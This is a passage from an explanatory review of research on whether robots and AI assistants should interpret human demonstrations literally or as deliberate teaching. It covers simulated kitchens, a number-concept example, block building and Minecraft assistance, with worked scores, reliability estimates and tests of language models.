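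These robots were literal learners, so the benefit came entirely from the teacher. The result is a reason to expect experienced users to teach, but it doesn't show how much a robot gains by assuming that they are teaching. The best pair of strategies also requires the person and the robot to agree on them beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call infeasible in reality.

### Learners that expect to be taught

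*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that expects the person to teach. In a simulated kitchen, the person wants soup, but the robot initially believes they want salad. Both recipes use tomatoes and toast, but only the salad has spinach. On the second turn, the person waits instead of adding spinach. A literal robot assumes the person is acting as if the robot already knew the recipe, and it fails to work out that they want soup. A pragmatic robot expects someone who wanted salad to make that clear by adding spinach, so it takes the pause as evidence that they want soup.

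The researchers also calculated how often the team would cook the right meal when there were four possible recipes. A higher β means that the simulated person chose the best action more reliably.

| Person's reliability | Literal person and literal robot | Pedagogical person and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

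The gains are large, but the simulated people behaved exactly as the robot expected. Both the person and the robot change between the table's columns, so it doesn't show how a pragmatic robot would do with someone who was just cooking. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) also tested the mixed pairs in simulation, and reports that the pedagogical teacher and pragmatic learner did best, reaching full accuracy twice as fast as the literal pair.

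Even two cooperative players can misunderstand each other. Fisac and colleagues describe a person with a red button and a blue button who wants a robot to fetch a red or a blue object. The blue button could mean the blue object or the red one, and either convention works if both sides expect it. People usually settle on the more obvious convention, but the robot's calculation doesn't guarantee it will choose the same one.

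For *Pedagogical learning*, Ouyang and Frank asked 39 people to help a friend learn four text patterns, such as "exactly five digits", by writing strings and marking whether each one matched. People often wrote a matching string and then edited it slightly so that it no longer matched, such as 12345 followed by 1234A. The edited strings are near misses, like those in the lesson on the angry face.

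The researchers then compared two programs. The literal one checked only whether the labels fitted each pattern. The pragmatic one also took into account how likely a teacher of each pattern would have been to choose those strings. For example, one person gave 01234, 00000 and 58432, all marked as matches. These fit both "exactly five digits" and "any number of digits". Someone teaching the second pattern would probably have varied the length, so a pragmatic learner has reason to favour the first.

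The pragmatic program generally did better, in one case reaching 80% accuracy compared with 25%, and never did worse. However, it had only three patterns to choose from each time, and its model of teaching drew on lessons that people had written for those same patterns. Ouyang and Frank also warn that wrong labels may do more harm to a learner that expects help. In their study, 6.6% of the labels were wrong.

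A pragmatic learner has also done well when people taught it live. In *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers*, Vaduguru, Fried and Pu (2023) trained a program on computer-generated examples chosen to set each text pattern apart from similar ones. Eleven people then taught 340 patterns to this program and two others, without knowing which was which. The pragmatic program's accuracy was 22.8 percentage points higher than the literal one's. It also matched the accuracy of a program trained on examples that people had written for 400 patterns. *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (2023) reports that people found a pragmatic program easier to communicate with and needed fewer examples.

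These people were deliberately trying to convey a pattern. Those in Vaduguru and colleagues' study also saw the program's best guess after each example, so they could correct it if it inferred too much from what they had shown. A robot that learns from a single recorded demonstration may have neither a demonstrator who was trying to teach nor a chance to be corrected.

### When the robot is wrong about the person

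Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake is safer: treating a teacher as someone who is just doing the task, or treating someone who is just doing the task as a teacher. They proved that the four possible pairings always rank in the same order, from best to worst:

1. pedagogical person and pragmatic robot
2. pedagogical person and literal robot
3. literal person and literal robot
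4. literal person and pragmatic robot

Neighbouring pairs can tie. The proof compares one pair with the next:

- The pragmatic robot responds to a pedagogical person in the best possible way, so no other robot can do better with that person.
- The pedagogical person chooses what to do with the literal robot in mind, so that robot does at least as well with them as with a literal person.
- The literal robot responds to a literal person in the best possible way, so the pragmatic robot can't do better with that person.

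The theorem covers any task in which the person and the robot share a payoff. The person doesn't have to teach perfectly, but their teaching must not make the literal robot do worse.

The even-number example shows how large the differences can be. The teacher shows one number to convey either "even" (2, 4, 6, 8, 10) or "power of two" (2, 4, 8). The score is the natural logarithm of the probability the learner gives to the right concept after seeing the number. A perfect score is 0, and a learner that always gives each concept 50% scores −0.693. This score suits the theorem because a learner gets the best average score by working out the probabilities with a correct model of the teacher.

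If the concept is "even", a 6 or a 10 rules out "power of two", so either learner is certain of the right answer and scores 0. A literal teacher shows 2, 4 or 8 instead 60% of the time, and a pedagogical teacher does so 36% of the time. After seeing one of these three numbers, the literal learner gives "even" a probability of 0.375, and the pragmatic learner gives it 0.265. If the concept is "power of two", the number is always 2, 4 or 8. The literal learner then gives the right answer a probability of 0.625, and the pragmatic learner gives it 0.735.

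| Teacher | Learner | Score for "even" | Score for "power of two" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogical | Pragmatic | 0.36 × ln 0.265 = −0.478 | ln 0.735 = −0.307 | −0.393 |
| Pedagogical | Literal | 0.36 × ln 0.375 = −0.353 | ln 0.625 = −0.470 | −0.412 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.60 × ln 0.375 = −0.588 | ln 0.625 = −0.470 | −0.529 |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 0.60 × ln 0.265 = −0.797 | ln 0.735 = −0.307 | −0.552 |

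The ranking of the scores matches the theorem, but the sizes of the differences are specific to this example. Here the teacher matters much more than the learner. Better teaching improves the literal learner's score by 0.118, and a learner that expects such teaching gains only another 0.019.

The ranking isn't enough to decide which robot to build, because the designer can't choose the person who teaches it. In this example, the pragmatic learner gains 0.019 if the teacher is pedagogical and loses 0.023 if the teacher is literal, so it is the better choice only if more than about 56% of teachers are pedagogical. That figure could be very different for other tasks. If the four pairings earned 10, 4, 3 and 2 points, the pragmatic learner would gain 6 points with a pedagogical teacher and lose only 1 with a literal one, so it would be the better choice if more than one teacher in seven was pedagogical.

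### What happened with real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested the pairings on the paths that the doing and showing groups took in Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile game. The robot had to pick the correct set of rewards from eight possibilities.

As the theorem implies, the pragmatic robot did worse with the doing group's paths than the literal robot did with the showing group's. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot when both learned from the showing group, though that difference could be due to chance. This was surprising because this group had been told to teach, and the researchers had used a model of teaching fitted to the same data. The pragmatic robot did better than the literal robot with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly.

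Milli and Dragan suspected that some people in the showing group were still mostly just doing the task. The model of a pedagogical person better described only 70% of them. In a simulated group with this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate, so the mixture explains only part of the result. Real people must also have differed from the model in other ways.

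A pragmatic robot was no better at inferring the rewards when it had a better model of people. This model mixed literal and pedagogical moves, and it predicted the showing group's paths much better than a model with only one kind of move.

Milli and Dragan show with a small example that a model can be better for predicting what people do but worse for inferring what they want. In a version with roads, two of the three people who want to reach A take the left road and one takes the middle road. Of the six who want to reach B, two take the middle road and four take the right road. One model matches these proportions exactly. A second model matches them for A but swaps them for B, so it predicts the routes less well.

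The robot is unsure of the goal only when someone takes the middle road. The first model then gives A and B equal probability, while the second gives B a probability of two thirds. Two of the three people on the middle road wanted B, so the second model gives the three correct answers a higher combined probability (1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.148, compared with 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.125).

The worse model does better here because the robot also wrongly assumes that the two goals are equally common, and one error partly offsets the other. That can't explain what went wrong in the tile game, where each set of rewards came up equally often. But the example shows that accurate predictions of people's behaviour don't guarantee that a robot will understand their goals.

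The human observers of these paths, by contrast, were slightly more accurate when they expected teaching. People may predict how other people teach better than the model does. If so, the problem is with the model rather than with pragmatic learning in general.

### A robot that nobody can correct

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) argue in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that a literal robot has a different weakness: it can leave the person with no way to correct it. In their example, a person and a robot take turns building a shape from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. A low shape needs two more blocks at the side, while a tall one needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the next block and the robot places the last.

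Suppose the robot starts out 80% sure that the person wants the tall shape. If the person puts a block on top, the robot becomes certain that they want the tall shape and completes it. If the person puts the block at the side, a literal robot assumes that someone who wanted the low shape would always do this, and that someone who wanted the tall one would do it half the time. It therefore raises the probability of the low shape from 20% to only 33% and still builds the tall one, and a person who wants the low shape can do nothing to prevent this.

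A pragmatic robot expects a person who wants the tall shape to start with the top block, because that makes the goal clear. If the person starts with the side block, the robot infers that they want the low shape and completes it. Signaling the goal takes no extra effort, because a person who wants the tall shape can start with either block.

But a literal person who wants the tall shape doesn't know about this signal, and will start at the side half the time. If 20% of people want the low shape, the robots will build the right shape this often:

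| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 80% | 60% |
| Pedagogical person | 80% | 100% |

The pragmatic robot is therefore more successful overall only if more than half of people are pedagogical. The literal robot fails everyone who wants the low shape, whatever they do, while the pragmatic robot fails people who want the tall shape only if they start at the side, which they could avoid by starting on top. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac emphasise this advantage, which remains even if the robot is wrong about how people usually behave. To benefit from it, people still have to discover which shape the robot infers from each starting block.

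The argument is strongest when the person has only one chance to influence the robot. If they could remove a misplaced block, even a literal robot might understand what they want. The guarantee that one action reveals the goal also applies only to tasks where each goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method by calculation, without participants.

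### Learning how people behave

A learner can assume that some teachers are literal and others are pedagogical. If it assumed an even split in the number example, it would expect a teacher of "even" to show a 4 with probability 0.16, halfway between 0.20 and 0.12. After seeing a 4, it would give "power of two" a probability of about 0.68.

| Learner | Score with a literal teacher | Score with a pedagogical teacher | Average if half of teachers are pedagogical |
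|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | −0.529 | −0.412 | −0.470 |
| Pragmatic | −0.552 | −0.393 | −0.473 |
| Assumes an even mixture | −0.534 | −0.399 | −0.466 |

The gain is small, but this learner is never far behind the better of the other two.

The learner could do better still by working out which kind of teacher it has, but this takes time. A pedagogical teacher of "even" shows a 6 or a 10 in 64% of lessons, compared with 40% for a literal teacher. Even if the learner found out the right answer after every lesson, it would typically need about 20 lessons on "even" before the odds favored one kind of teacher by ten to one. Lessons on "power of two" wouldn't help, because both kinds of teacher choose examples of it the same way.

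Some habits, such as how far ahead a mushroom guide was thinking or what a dog trainer meant by silence, are easier to detect than the much subtler differences that Milli and Dragan's robot had to infer from people's movements.

With enough recordings, a program can learn how people behave without a ready-made theory of teaching. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied cooperative inverse reinforcement learning to the building game Minecraft. An assistant helped a player build a house without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10^400 structures.

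The researchers recorded 18 sessions in which five people built houses, working alone in half the sessions and with an experienced player's help in the other half. Programs that imitated these recordings predicted people's actions much better than programs that tried to build the house as well as possible. For the final assistant, they used a model of the player that combined imitation with planning.

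In a test with real players, the assistant significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. Players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for a human expert and 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating the expert. It also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and a player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed others as well, treating the correction as information about the whole wall.

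Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare assistants designed for literal players with ones designed for pedagogical players, so their study can't settle which assumption is better. But it shows that a designer can base an assistant's predictions about people on how they behave around a helper. The designer needs suitable recordings of that behavior, and people may behave differently with a new assistant.

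### Estimating how reliable people are

Other researchers estimate how reliably a person acts, represented by β, rather than whether the person is teaching. Programs that infer rewards often use the same β for everyone and for every kind of input. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimated β separately for each kind of input. They first had people pursue known goals and chose the β that best explained their responses.

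They found that it is safer to underestimate people's reliability than to overestimate it. Suppose option A is one point better than option B, but the person chooses B by mistake. If the program assumes that β, the person's reliability, is 1, it will conclude that B is 2.7 times as likely as A to be the option that is one point better. If it assumes that β is 5, it will conclude that B is 148 times as likely. When people make no mistakes, assuming a low β makes the program less confident, but the true reward is still among those that best explain their choices.

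A person's reliability also affects which kind of input the program should ask for. An unreliable person giving a demonstration has many options and will often choose one that reveals little. A well-designed comparison leaves out such uninformative options. In simulations, comparisons were therefore more informative than demonstrations when people were unreliable, even if they were equally unreliable at both.

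Ghosal and colleagues tested this with seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five goals. Slippery controls made the demonstrations difficult. Estimating β improved what the program learned from demonstrations, and helped most when the program could choose between the two kinds of input. It helped less with comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

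However, a person can act inefficiently because they are teaching. A program that estimates only β may rate someone as careless when they loop over an orange tile to show that it is safe. It would then give less weight to a demonstration that the person made especially informative. An estimate of β made while someone was just doing a task could also be wrong once they began to teach.

Teaching may still be possible when β is moderate. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, teachers did best with a robot that expected people to be fairly reliable but not perfect. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a route, while one that expects perfection may find the same route equally likely under many rewards, so the teacher can't use it to show which reward is right.

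The data needed to estimate β is still hard to get. Ghosal and colleagues could estimate it because they had told people what to aim for. A company that wants to learn what its users like doesn't know the right answers in advance, so it would need to estimate reliability and preferences together. In simulations, estimating β also failed to help when the simulated people were too optimistic about what would happen, because that error didn't resemble random mistakes.

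### Tests with language models

Language models often learn a task from a few examples in a prompt, so they too have to judge what the examples imply. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on a larger version of the number example. The models saw numbers supposedly produced by a computer program and had to say which others the program would produce.

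If the program produces 2, 16 and 4, the rule is more likely to be "powers of two" than "even numbers". The researchers count 7 powers of two up to 100, compared with 50 even numbers, so a random draw would produce these three numbers about 364 times as often under the narrower rule ((50/7)³ ≈ 364). People tend to favour the narrower rule in such cases, but the models showed no strong sign of favouring it when they answered directly. They favoured it more when the prompt listed properties of each number, such as whether it was even or a power of two, and GPT-4o's answers then came close to people's.

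All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Many newer models reason at length before answering, which may help them consider the possible rules without such a list. The test also used random examples, so it measured the kind of inference a literal learner makes. A pragmatic learner would also have to infer why a teacher chose those numbers and left out others.

A learner may have more reason to assume that it is being taught when its teacher is a language model. Most of the models that Harootonian and colleagues tested chose hints much as the study's ideal teacher would. Developers can also check a model's teaching habits before another program learns from it, which is harder to do with millions of users.

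### Asking instead of assuming

A learner can sometimes ask a question whose answer doesn't depend on how the person teaches. Suppose the person gives 4 as an example of a concept that could be "even" or "power of two". The learner could ask whether 6 also belongs to the concept. The person would give the same answer whether they chose the 4 carefully or named the first number that came to mind, and the learner would then know which of the two concepts it was.

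To avoid asking too often, a learner could work out both the literal and the pragmatic interpretation, and ask only when they lead to different actions. In the block example, both robots would build the tall shape if the person started on top, so the learner wouldn't need to ask. If the person started at the side, the two robots would act differently, and one question about the last block would prevent a mistake. If 20% of people wanted the low shape, the robot would have to ask 60% of literal people but only 20% of pedagogical ones.

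Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the usual way of training chatbots discourages questions, because people rate single replies and a question doesn't yet give them what they asked for. They propose training a chatbot over whole conversations with simulated users whose goals it can't see. Asking a question would then be rewarded if it led to better help later. They have tested this approach in Minecraft but not with a chatbot. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) describes a system that infers people's goals from conversation instead of choosing from a fixed list, though the researchers tested it mainly on computer-generated conversations.

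Asking a question can still mislead a learner that hasn't considered the correct concept. Suppose the person who said 4 meant "not a prime number" (4, 6, 8, 9, 10). If the learner asked whether 6 belongs too, they would truthfully say yes, and a learner that had considered only "even" and "power of two" would wrongly conclude that the concept was "even".
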